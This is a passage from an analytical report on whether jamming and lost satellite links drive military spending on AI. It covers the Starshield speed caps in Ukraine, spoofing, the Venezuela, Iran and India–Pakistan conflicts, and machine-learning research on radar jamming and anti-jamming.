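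Jamming is a more convincing explanation for demand for visual navigation than for demand for terminal guidance. A satellite receiver is cheap, works at night and in cloud, and gives a position anywhere on the route. Few buyers would replace or supplement it with a camera and a library of images if they could count on the satellite signal. Visual navigation doesn't save a pilot either, since a drone with working GPS can follow a planned route by itself. Terminal guidance would attract buyers even without jamming because it helps less skilled pilots perform better and makes moving vehicles easier to hit.

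The sums are small by the standards of military budgets. At The Fourth Law's price of $50 to $100, modules for 10,000 drones would cost at most $1 million. Fitting one to each of the 8 million FPV drones Ukraine says it can make each year would cost $400 million to $800 million. Those figures exclude development and the more expensive long-range drones, but they show that a force can greatly change the way it fights without spending much on AI. Even if jamming at the front explains much of what Ukraine buys, it may therefore account for only a little of what richer states spend.

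## Evidence from other recent operations: the Starshield cut-off, Venezuela, Iran, India and Pakistan

Jamming is constant along the Ukrainian front, and both armies adapt to it week by week. Other recent operations were single events in which one side lost a link, a sensor or a navigation signal, and its government then decided what to buy. Each is a small test of whether losing information leads to spending on AI. The cases are few, and governments keep the technical details secret. Most public accounts of an electronic attack come from the side that carried it out and considers it a success. The Starshield cut-off is an exception, because the losing side complained in public and journalists had sources in both Kyiv and Washington.

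### The Starshield cut-off

Starlink is a satellite internet network run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Starshield is its military-grade version and uses the same satellites. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), Ukraine gained access to Starshield in December 2024. The article also cites a report that Germany pays for the service under a contract that runs to April 2027.

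For a drone that flies far behind the front, a satellite link has advantages over ground radio because hills and the curve of the earth do not block it and the antenna faces the sky, away from most jammers. Musk called Starlink the only system that nobody can jam or blow up, at least for now, according to AFP's *Musk Accuses Ukraine of Violating Starlink's Terms of Service* (2026). Militarnyi published photographs of Starlink terminals on Hornets, the semi-autonomous drones that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles, so even drones with substantial onboard software may depend on the link.

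On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that drones with Starshield terminals were losing their connection above 160 km/h, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Units in the field reported losing the connection at lower speeds. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that the 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some drone missions near Huliaipole, in the south-east. Kirill Lyukov, head of the drone department at a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, told Militarnyi that at least three units regularly lost the link at 75 km/h.

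The lowest figures may come from terminals that lost their exemption from Starlink's speed limit in Ukraine, which would match much of what these units described. Ordinary terminals there already cut out at around 70 to 90 km/h, a restriction that followed the blocking of Russian users in occupied territory. Ukrainian forces have special accounts that lift this limit. Lyukov did not rule out a software fault.

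A speed cap disables a terminal on a fast drone but not the same terminal in a trench. A Shahed cruises at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor drone that must stay below 160 km/h cannot catch one from behind. Ukrainian officials said the restrictions slowed interceptors and complicated strikes on Russian forces and supply lines in occupied territory, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Most FPV drones use ground radio or cable, so the restrictions affected them little.

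The first reports described an outage of about a day. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on the morning of 15 October that the system was working again, but a source in the ministry told Reuters that terminals in motion still cut out above 160 km/h. ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026) reports that officials did not announce the end of the caps until 24 October.

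The caps returned within weeks. On 12 November, Militarnyi's *New Starshield Restrictions in Ukraine Complicate Russian Drone Interceptions* (2026) reported that troops had been noticing new limits for several days. Military sources cited in Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026) said that by 27 November the limits covered only occupied territory, where they hampered Ukraine's middle-strike campaign.

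### Who gave the order

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message saying the service needed to be slowed. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request. Musk wrote on X that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield. Meduza (2026) reported his post alongside an anonymous White House statement saying the administration had nothing to do with the disruption.

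On 20 October, Ward, Andrews and Dawsey (2026) gave a different account in *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, reporting that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown. Their sources said that SpaceX representatives then called the White House to agree to say that the two had coordinated in advance. If so, some officials who attributed the decision to the White House may have been repeating a story created afterwards. But one of the sources also said that Musk and President Trump had discussed the matter before the slowdown.

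On 24 October Musk added that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for offensive strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, replied that the civilian service's speed limit made such strikes impossible. Musk described the civilian service as open to "civilian or defensive use", but the published terms quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) also exclude defensive weapons.

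The most likely motive was political, as Washington wanted Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian refineries, which Trump blamed for high fuel prices. The cut-off did not directly affect those attacks because, as Lyukov pointed out, Ukraine has never been able to use Starlink over Russian territory. It did harm Ukraine's air defence and its strikes in occupied areas, so it looks more like a way to put pressure on Ukraine than an attempt to block the refinery attacks directly.

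Military planners elsewhere in Europe can draw much the same lesson whichever account is right. Despite a paid contract, someone in an allied country switched off a link that the enemy had not managed to jam.

### Other satellites or more autonomy

Most of the visible response concerned satellites. Shares in Eutelsat, the French company that owns the OneWeb network, jumped the day the news broke. About a week later, the Finnish firms ICEYE and Nokia announced an agreement with Ukraine's Defence Ministry to explore a satellite communications system under Ukrainian control. Novelly and Demarest (2026) report in *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* that the first satellites should launch in 2028. At the start of December, armed forces were still rushing to find alternatives, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026) in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink.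 Its NATO allies want their own*.

None of these can quickly replace Starlink. OneWeb has a little over 600 satellites, and an independent consultant told Reuters that the cost, weight, bulk and power consumption of its terminals limit their use at the front. Ukraine would also have to replace thousands of terminals, because those made for Starlink do not work with other networks. The European Union's planned constellation, IRIS², is years from operation, according to another Reuters report, *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (The Straits Times, 2026).

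Some of this demand existed before October. *Ukraine Prioritizes Developing National Satellite Communications System* (Lapaiev, 2025) described Ukrainian plans for a national system eighteen months earlier, with the stated aim of relying less on Starlink. Within a week of the cut-off, *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported a Canadian contract worth CA$2.3 billion for the Telesat Lightspeed network, but governments take far longer than a week to negotiate contracts of that size. The cut-off probably strengthened the case for these existing projects and brought some announcements forward.

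After losing access to Starlink, Russia also turned to its Yamal satellites, and troops complained about the terminals, according to Supercluster, a space news outlet. Part of the problem is that Yamal satellites sit in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, while Starlink's are at roughly 550 km. By the inverse-square rule, a signal of the same power arrives more than 4,000 times weaker, so the terminal needs a much larger antenna. Sending a drone's video to the pilot and the pilot's reply back through the satellite would also take nearly half a second in total, during which a drone flying at 50 m/s travels about 24 metres.

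There is much less evidence of new demand for autonomy. A drone battalion of Ukraine's 59th Brigade told Militarnyi that everyone had known this day would come and that some systems did not need Starlink. Those systems might use onboard navigation, but they might equally use ground radio or relay drones. NV's report on the ministry's response, *Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions* (2026), mentions only backup communication channels.

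There are still good reasons to expect such demand. New satellites will not arrive before 2028, whereas Ukrainian drone makers can modify their aircraft within weeks. Better software is one of the few remedies available in the meantime, but a middle-strike drone needs much more of it than an FPV drone does. Terminal guidance steers an FPV drone for only a few seconds, towards a target that a pilot has already marked. A drone flying at 180 km/h to a road 160 km behind the front would spend 53 minutes without a link. It would have to navigate, search the road and choose a vehicle by itself, and its owners may not be willing to allow this.

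Public announcements probably exaggerate the shift towards satellites, because a satellite deal involves ministers and investors and has to be announced, while a drone maker can change its software without telling anyone. The narrower limits in November allow a better test, because they affected strike drones over occupied territory far more than drones over Ukrainian-held land. If losing the satellite link drives spending on autonomy, Ukraine should now be buying more autonomy for middle-strike drones than for interceptors.

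Autonomy cannot replace every kind of lost information. Better software aboard an interceptor, for example, does little to help people who have no warning of a missile. President Zelensky said that during the same two nights in October, Ukraine's partners gave no warning of Russian ballistic missile attacks on Kyiv. American satellites detect the heat of such launches, and Marc DeVore of Chatham House, a British think tank, told Reuters that Europe has nothing equivalent.

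### False positions over Kyiv and the Baltic

Ukraine also uses electronic attack against missiles. Earlier in 2026, two Russian ballistic missiles aimed at a government site in Kyiv fell into the Dnipro river. A Ukrainian jamming unit called Night Watch says it diverted them with Lima, its system for spoofing satellite navigation. Around that time, phones in the city showed their location as Peru, whose capital is Lima (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026, *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare*).

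Spoofing can work against a missile that uses satellite positions to correct the drift of its inertial navigation. A false position makes the missile steer to correct an error that does not exist. Even a small deception can matter, because a missile that goes one degree off course for its last 30 km lands about 520 metres from its target, which in a riverside city may put it in the water.

The phones show that someone was transmitting false signals over Kyiv, but they do not prove that the signals diverted the missiles. Missiles also miss because of faulty parts, poor programming or damage from air defence. A convincing test would compare where many missiles landed with Lima switched on and off. Both Ukraine and Russia have reasons to keep such records secret, and Night Watch has an interest in the success of its equipment.

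If Lima works as its operators say, it is a cheap way to defeat an expensive weapon, and its basic method does not require AI. Any resulting demand for AI is more likely to come from Russia, which could equip its missiles to check their position against the ground below, as it has done with its Geran drones.

Interference with satellite navigation around the Baltic Sea affects people who are not at war. Estonia and its neighbours blame transmitters in Russia. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because of interference with GPS, which the airport's approach procedure required. The airline suspended the route for about a month while the airport set up an approach that used ground-based radio beacons, a decades-old technology. An army advancing into enemy territory cannot install beacons in the same way, because it is moving and does not control the land around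 it.

The Baltic evidence is unusually open. Airliners broadcast their position and a measure of its accuracy, so anyone with a receiver can map navigation failures independently of governments. These maps do not show what armed forces buy in response, and the intentions behind the interference are unclear. Some of it may be a by-product of Russia protecting its own bases from Ukrainian drones.

### Venezuela

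US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026, in an operation that came about as close to information dominance as any in recent history. MacDonald and Nikolaienko report that it began with electronic warfare that left Venezuelan forces unable to see or communicate.

The raid is weak evidence of what electronic attack achieves by itself. American commanders said that more than 150 aircraft took part, and the operation combined jamming with air strikes, surprise and months of intelligence work, so its outcome does not show which of these were necessary. Venezuela's air defences may also have been in poor condition or slow to react, regardless of the jamming.

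It is also hard to learn from Venezuela's response, because the raid removed the leader who would have ordered one. Other countries that saw Venezuelan radars fail may have changed their plans, but there is little public evidence so far that they have bought anything they would not have bought anyway. A state that expects to lose its radars and radios in the first hour could buy autonomous weapons that need neither, but it could also bury telephone cables, disperse its launchers or give local commanders authority to fire without orders.

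### The war on Iran

According to MacDonald and Nikolaienko, the United States first deployed a new signal-jamming jet in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The description fits the EA-37B Compass Call, a converted business jet that disrupts enemy communications and radar from a distance. The US Air Force began that programme in the 2010s, years before it could know how well the aircraft would perform over Iran, though the war may affect how many it buys.

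Software played a larger part in the choice of targets. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help staff find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It is uncertain how much of that pace came from the software. Armed forces usually spend months preparing the target list for the first day of a war, and in earlier wars they could also have struck such a list quickly if they had enough aircraft and missiles.

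One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

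The explanations in the press reports can all be true. A database may list a building as military years after its use has changed. Software that works from the database will propose the building quickly, and a tired officer may approve it. If one entry in a hundred is out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day makes ten such mistakes. Checking every target is feasible, at least in staff time. If each check took half an hour, 42 people working 12-hour shifts could review the whole list in a day, provided that they had recent images and the authority to reject targets.

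Minab therefore shows a limit of information dominance unrelated to jamming. The United States could see and communicate far better than Iran could. This advantage helped it act on what it believed but did not make those beliefs correct, because damaging an opponent's information does not update one's own records.

The information advantage also failed to give the United States control of the wider war. Reuters reported in October that Iran had since attacked energy facilities and that the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, was still largely shut. Experts blamed the rise in energy prices mainly on this war, while Trump blamed Ukraine's refinery strikes. The war thus contributed to the dispute in which Ukraine lost some of its information.

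Maven, like other fusion software, is weak evidence that jamming drives spending, because the US would want its speed even if Iran had no jammers.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. Both countries used large numbers of drones, and both claimed to have won the contest for information. The Indian government said its air force had bypassed and jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and completed its mission in 23 minutes. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian fighters and credited a network that passed data between its aircraft, ground radars and other sensors. India later admitted losing aircraft but disputed the number.

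A Reuters investigation in August 2025, which drew on officials from both countries, suggested that the most damaging failure was one of intelligence. Indian pilots wrongly believed they were outside the range of Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles. An accurate estimate of that range would have helped them, and jamming might have too.

Both countries then raised their defence budgets. In June 2025 Pakistan announced an increase of about 20 per cent, to 2.55 trillion rupees, or some $9 billion. India's budget of February 2026 raised defence spending by about 15 per cent, to roughly 7.85 trillion Indian rupees. The year before the fighting, the increases had been about 18 per cent in Pakistan and 9.5 per cent in India. Pakistan's later increase was much larger in real terms than its earlier one, because inflation had fallen from more than 20 per cent to about 5 per cent in between.

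The timing makes it likely that the war raised spending in both countries. The share that went to AI or electronic warfare is much harder to estimate, because the totals also cover pay, fuel, fighters and missiles. In The Week's *The invisible battlefield* (2026), the retired Indian general Philip Campose called AI-enabled dominance of the spectrum an urgent strategic imperative for a country with two advanced adversaries. His opinion article shows that the argument has supporters within the military profession, but not that the finance ministry has accepted it.

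Drone purchases are a narrower measure. An Indian industry body told Reuters shortly after the fighting that the country might spend up to $470 million on unmanned aircraft over one to two years, about three times the earlier level. Many of those drones would contain little AI. Even if India spent it all in one year, the total would be about 0.6 per cent of its defence budget at the time.

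## Evidence from experiments and simulations: machine learning in jamming and anti-jamming

Software's contribution is hard to measure in wartime because tactics, equipment and luck all change at once. Laboratory researchers can hold everything else constant. Their work is also the main public evidence on cognitive electronic warfare, since armed forces keep the performance of their jammers secret, while universities and some defence firms publish algorithms and simulations. If learning systems outperform older equipment, competition in the spectrum gives defence ministries a technical reason to buy them. If the systems need constant retraining, ministries will have to keep paying after the purchase.

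### Threat libraries

A combat aircraft usually carries a receiver that listens for enemy radars. To identify one, the receiver measures the signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and how often they repeat, then looks for a match in a stored library of known radars. The library can also hold a response that engineers chose in advance, such as a type of jamming. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call this a "memory game".

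Matching signals against a library worked well when technicians had to swap circuit boards to change a radar's waveform, because analysts had years to record each new type. In a software-defined radar, a program shapes the waveform, so the crew can transmit one that nobody has recorded and change it again moments later. The library then has no entry to match. Loosening the match would catch more variants but cause more false alarms, because some modern radar signals resemble commercial communications.

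Vedula and colleagues interviewed people who update the Air Force's threat libraries and aircraft software, and collected estimates of how long each step takes.

| Step | Best case | Typical case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Assemble intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
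| Write the new library file | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if intelligence is missing |
| Test the update for an F-16 | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Load it onto the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or no update |

The rows cannot be added into a single total because urgent updates can skip some of the early steps. Even so, the process is far too slow for the most agile radars. Vedula and colleagues think aircraft must respond to these within seconds or minutes. The size of the library is also a problem. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Ups Funding for Autonomous Electronic Warfare Work* (2016) described building the F-35 fighter's library as one of the programme's biggest challenges.

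Vedula and colleagues recommend better databases and quicker testing, which would close part of the gap without any AI. But someone has to record a signal before it can enter a library, so even an overnight update comes too late if a waveform first appears during an attack.

### BLADE and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded two programmes to develop software that could work out a response on the spot. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) dealt with radio links. DARPA's contract notice, *Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE)* (2011), dates its start to around February 2011. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) began in mid-2012.

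DARPA gave the ARC software four tasks. It had to pick an unknown radar out of the surrounding signals, work out what threat the radar posed, create and transmit a countermeasure, and judge from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure had worked. The last task is especially difficult because the jammer cannot see the enemy's screen. If the radar stops tracking the aircraft, the countermeasure may have worked, or the crew may have changed modes for some other reason. A system that misjudges the cause will draw the wrong conclusion about which countermeasures work.

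BLADE reached flight tests in 2016. According to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016), Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew it on a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft, and collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. A company announcement in RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) said the programme had countered advanced threats in "minutes, not months". That would be much faster than laboratory work, but the claim comes from the contractor. DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the programme as complete.

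ARC moved from the laboratory into a Navy project. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* reported in 2016 that the company's version had worked in a closed-loop test, in which the simulated threat reacts to the jamming. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Leidos to develop electronic warfare (EW) adaptive radar countermeasures software* describes a later $58.9 million order to adapt the technology for the jammer on the Navy's F/A-18 fighters by February 2024. L3Harris, which makes the jammer, had already run the algorithms with real electronic-warfare hardware in a test environment. The Navy work was due to end nearly twelve years after ARC began. Ukrainian forces adopted terminal guidance for drones within a year or two, but a fighter's defences need far more testing than a disposable drone.

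Programmable radars and radios are a better explanation for why DARPA started both programmes than cheap commercial AI, because the programmes began before deep learning transformed commercial image recognition. Not all military users of electronic warfare were asking for AI, however. Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, recalled in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that many people had first thought AI in this field was impossible or unnecessary. He also saw commercial advances as a good reason to develop autonomous systems at that point, so those advances may help explain why the work continued.

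### Jamming as a learning problem

Much of the recent academic work uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards those that have earned the most. Researchers must specify what the radar or jammer can observe, what it can do, how they score the results and how the software updates its choices.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, simulated a radar facing three kinds of jamming: noise aimed at the radar's frequency, a single false target, and a dense cluster of false targets. A neural network identifies the kind of jamming, while a separate passive receiver measures its frequency and bandwidth. The radar changes frequency to counter noise or a single false target. To counter a cluster, it sends a decoy pulse that outlasts the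 jammer's listening period, then transmits on another frequency.

For aimed noise, the radar earns 30 points if its signal lies entirely outside the jammed band and loses 100 if it lies entirely inside. If the two bands partly overlap, the reward is the ratio of the radar's signal to the interference and noise. These values determine how cautious the radar becomes, because a frequency change that either escapes completely or fails completely has a positive expected reward only if it escapes more than 77 per cent of the time. At lower odds, the radar does better on a partly jammed frequency that gives a small positive reward.

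The radar updates its choices with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total reward that will follow from each action. Suppose the network's estimate for changing frequency is 20 points. The change earns 30 points, and the best next action is worth 40. If the designers count future points at 90 per cent of their value, the estimate should have been 30 + 0.9 × 40, or 66. The software adjusts the network slightly to reduce this 46-point error, and repeats the process over many stored examples.

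The rewards levelled off after about 600 training episodes. An older learning algorithm took about 800 episodes against aimed noise, and its rewards never levelled off against either kind of false target. The network that identified the jamming was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 94 per cent for three alternatives. The margins in the paper's abstract differ from those in its results table, which is a reason to give small differences little weight.

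The simulated jammer was also easy to predict. It centred its noise on the radar's frequency in the previous step, and the noise was at most four times as wide as the radar's 28 MHz signal. A radar that moved by more than 70 MHz at every step would always escape without learning anything, if its equipment could tune that far. Wang and colleagues compared their system's decisions with another learning algorithm's, not with a fixed rule like this, so the results do not show that the radar needed machine learning to beat this jammer.

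### Regret and the speed of learning

A radar can train in simulation for as long as its designers like, but in combat it has to learn while the enemy is jamming it. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how many pulses this learning takes. Their simulated radar divides each pulse into four parts and chooses one of three frequencies for each, giving 81 possible patterns. The jammer spoils any part whose frequency it matches.

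Online convex optimisation is a way of making repeated decisions when the cost of each choice becomes known only afterwards. Liu and colleagues give every pulse a cost between 0, for a clear echo, and 1, for a useless one. They then judge the radar by its "regret", which compares its costs with those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight:

regret = total cost of the radar's choices − total cost of the best fixed strategy

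If a radar's total loss over 1,000 pulses is 400 and the best fixed strategy would have lost 250, the regret is 150, or 0.15 per pulse. With a good algorithm, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of pulses. A hundred times as many pulses then produce at most about ten times as much regret, so the average per pulse falls to about a tenth or less.

A radar can have low regret of this kind and still perform poorly. If the jammer reacts to what the radar does, every fixed strategy may be bad, so matching the best of them may achieve little. Liu and colleagues therefore also use a stricter measure, "universal regret", which can compare the radar with the best choice for each pulse.

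A standard algorithm learns only from the pattern it has just transmitted. Liu and colleagues' radar also observes which frequencies the jammer used and calculates how well each of the 81 patterns would have worked. Their best version records what the jammer did after each recent sequence of moves and uses this record to predict the jammer's next move. The table shows how many pulses each method needed before the radar's signal was consistently about twice as strong as the noise and jamming combined. The times are based on the simulated radar's rate of 1,000 pulses a second.

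| Jammer | Liu and colleagues' best algorithm | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits | 8 pulses (0.008 seconds) | 40,000 pulses (40 seconds) |
| Reacts to the last two pulses by a fixed rule | 1,200 pulses (1.2 seconds) | 200,000 pulses (3 minutes 20 seconds) |
| Reacts to the last two pulses, with some randomness | 2,200 pulses (2.2 seconds) | 1.2 million pulses (20 minutes) |

An aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers 550 metres in 2.2 seconds and 300 km in 20 minutes. Against the hardest jammer, the first algorithm could be useful during an engagement, while the deep Q-network would probably have to learn beforehand.

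The result depends on the jammer having a short memory and never changing its rule. There are 6,561 possible sequences of two radar pulses and 531,441 of three, so a jammer with a slightly longer memory could be much harder to learn. A jammer that changed its rule would also make the radar's record misleading.

### How much of the gain comes from learning

Learning can also take place entirely before a battle. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a network to place four radars facing three jammers so that the radars covered as much as possible of a 20 km by 120 km area. Two of the five authors work for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence electronics firm.

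Older algorithms for this problem start with a batch of possible layouts and improve them over many rounds. They took 25 to 31 minutes on average, while the trained network took 0.25 seconds. In 500 simulated cases, the network covered an average of 93.9 per cent of the area, compared with 93.8 per cent for the better of the older algorithms. The speed comparison overstates the network's advantage because the network ran on a graphics processor while the older algorithms ran on an ordinary one, and because it excludes training time.

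The advance is therefore in speed rather than coverage, and its value depends on the task. If crews need an hour to drive the radars to new sites and set them up, cutting planning from half an hour to almost nothing shortens the whole move by about a third. The speed would be more useful to a commander who wanted to compare hundreds of possible enemy layouts before choosing sites. But the simulated jammers stayed still in known positions, and finding a real jammer may take longer than planning around it.

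Human insight improved coverage more than learning did. The researchers noticed that radars at the edge of the permitted zone provided most of the useful coverage. In a smaller test, restricting one of the older algorithms to that edge raised its average coverage from 92.3 to 93.4 per cent. They also penalised the network for placing radars far from evenly spaced positions. Without that penalty, the network's coverage fell to 88.8 per cent, well below that of the older algorithms.

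Liu and colleagues similarly gained much of their speed by giving the algorithm built-in knowledge of how radar and jammer interact. This is some evidence that militaries cannot apply commercial AI directly to electronic warfare. Vedula and colleagues took a similar view in 2021, writing that commercial methods, which succeed with faces and other familiar data, need significant development before they work on military signals, because good labelled examples are scarce.

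### Deceiving a trained receiver

Machine learning also gives the enemy something new to attack, because a small, carefully chosen change to an input can make a neural network give the wrong answer. In October, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to radar in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, a study from China's National University of Defense Technology. They slightly altered simulated jamming signals so that a network would mistake one kind of jamming for another.

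Nine networks of different designs had identified the original signals with at least 98 per cent accuracy. On average, the altered signals had a 67 per cent success rate in fooling networks to which the attackers had no direct access, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method. The success rate depended on how much the target network differed from the one the attackers had used to prepare the signals, and ranged from about 43 to 77 per cent between different families of network.

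If a radar uses its label for the jamming to choose a response, as in Wang and colleagues' design, a wrong label might lead it to send a decoy pulse when it needed to change frequency. High accuracy against ordinary jamming does not reliably predict accuracy against an opponent who is trying to cause mistakes.

The test favoured the attackers, who knew the format of the data that the target networks used. The source and target networks also used the same simulated signals, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what an enemy had trained on. The 67 per cent figure measures wrong labels, not lost aircraft or missed targets, and a radar with other ways of checking a label might recover from the error.

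### When both sides learn

Wang et al., Liu et al. and Cai et al. all tested their systems against jammers that followed a script or stayed in place. None of them let both sides learn, so claims about that case rest on reasoning from simple games, not on experimental results.

Suppose a radar can use three equally good frequencies and a jammer can block one of them on each pulse. A radar that chooses at random loses a third of its pulses on average, and the jammer cannot improve on this however much data it collects. Now suppose the radar learns that the jammer rarely blocks the third frequency and starts to use it all the time. It loses few pulses until the jammer learns this too. The jammer can then block every pulse, which leaves the radar worse off than if it had kept choosing at random.

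Each side's data describe how its opponent used to behave, so they lose value and can do harm once the opponent adapts. The radar has to notice the change, discard some of what it has learned and relearn. If relearning takes 2.2 seconds, as it did for Liu and colleagues' best algorithm against the hardest jammer, an opponent that changes its rule every minute keeps the radar at a disadvantage for just under 4 per cent of the time. An opponent that changes its rule every ten seconds raises this to 22 per cent. A deep Q-network that needed 20 minutes would not finish relearning before either opponent changed its rule again.

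Some of the relearning can happen in flight at little extra cost, but much of it requires a force to send aircraft or ships to record new signals, have analysts label them, retrain the software and test it again. Vedula and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that collecting and preparing data makes up 80 per cent of the work in machine learning. Computing power may be a minor expense by comparison, at least for small systems. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on one workstation with a graphics card made for video games.

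Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system costs 100 units to develop, including 80 for data. If an enemy change makes half of the data useless, replacing it would cost 40 units, before any testing. One such change a year would add 160 units over the next four years, so the upkeep of a learning system could cost more than its development.

Some data would stay useful for longer. An enemy can rewrite a radar's software quickly, but replacing its antenna or amplifier takes much longer, and small manufacturing flaws can leave traces in its signal whatever software it runs. Recordings of civilian phones and broadcasters also remain useful when an enemy changes tactics. However, a rival's peacetime data set may lack the most important signals, the wartime reserve modes.

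Threat libraries also need constant updating, so a force that replaces them already has a recurring cost. A system that adapts in flight might save some of the work on the ground, but Vedula and colleagues expect demand for trained analysts to grow because the algorithms need more data than the libraries did. Colonel Joshua Koslov, who led the Air Force wing responsible for much of this work, said in an interview, "Our weapon is going to be data, EW data" (Demarest, 2023, *US Air Force electronic warfare commander seeks spectrum dominance*). If so, paying for that data will be more like funding intelligence every year than like buying a new jammer. Rivals could also increase their spending in response to each other, even if neither buys more equipment.

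### From simulation to the field

The four recent studies used only simulation. ARC's contractors connected the software to real jamming hardware, but the public accounts describe test environments, not encounters with an enemy. BLADE had the most realistic tests, because it flew on an aircraft and worked with signals from real radios and phones.

Simulated signals are much cleaner than real ones. In a simulation, researchers know which jammer produced each signal, whereas a receiver in combat may pick up unlabelled fragments of many weak signals at once. Liu and colleagues assume that the radar can detect which frequencies the jammer used. If it sometimes misidentifies them, its record of the jammer's behaviour will contain errors and learning will take longer. Published studies also tend to report the algorithm that performed best, in a setting that its designers chose.

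Even field trials can give misleading results. Vedula and colleagues warn that a learning system may pick up the quirks of a test range's transmitters instead of features it would meet in an enemy radar. Two aircraft with the same software may also come to differ on whether a signal is classified as a threat, because their systems have learned from different flights. Testers can check a fixed library once and know what every aircraft will do, but they have no established way to certify a system that keeps changing.

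Vedula and colleagues report that in March 2021 the US Air Force was asking industry for cognitive technology for the F-15 fighter that was at least at the laboratory-model stage. They judged the field only moderately mature because nobody had yet fielded the algorithms and trained them on large amounts of real data. AI has advanced a great deal in the five years since that judgement, but the shortage of data has been slower to change. Xing and colleagues still used simulated signals in October 2026 because records of real radar engagements are classified.

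Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the field has advanced beyond the published work. Tilghman declined to discuss test methods or schedules. He did predict, while DARPA was still testing the two systems outside the laboratory, that the technology would be available in five to ten years. Military researchers may hold the realistic data that academics lack, and they have no reason to publish a success that would help an enemy. But officials can also use secrecy to protect a disappointing programme from criticism.

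There is also evidence that simpler methods can be enough. Squad X, a DARPA programme to equip small infantry units, included systems that detect and attack enemy signals. AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* reported that these systems could make smart decisions without AI. An infantry unit may face only a few kinds of radio, and a short list of good rules could cover most of them. The technical case for machine learning is stronger for an aircraft that meets an unfamiliar radar and has seconds to respond, but there is the least public evidence from the field for that situation.

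## Evidence from United States strategy documents and war games

Experiments can show what machine learning might add to a jammer or a radar, but not why a government chose to pay for it. The United States publishes much of its reasoning about such choices. Three times since the 1950s, American officials have pursued what is now called an offset strategy, which answers a rival's advantage with a different kind of strength instead of matching it. If fear of losing information drives American spending on AI, that fear should appear among officials' stated reasons for investing in AI specifically.

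### Sensors and precision against Soviet numbers

*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of an offset to President Eisenhower, who relied on nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army because matching it would have cost too much. By the mid-1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal had made the American nuclear threat hard to believe, and the Warsaw Pact outnumbered NATO in Europe by about three to one. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 also alarmed American planners, because both sides used equipment like that of the superpowers and losses in armoured units reached 50 per cent.

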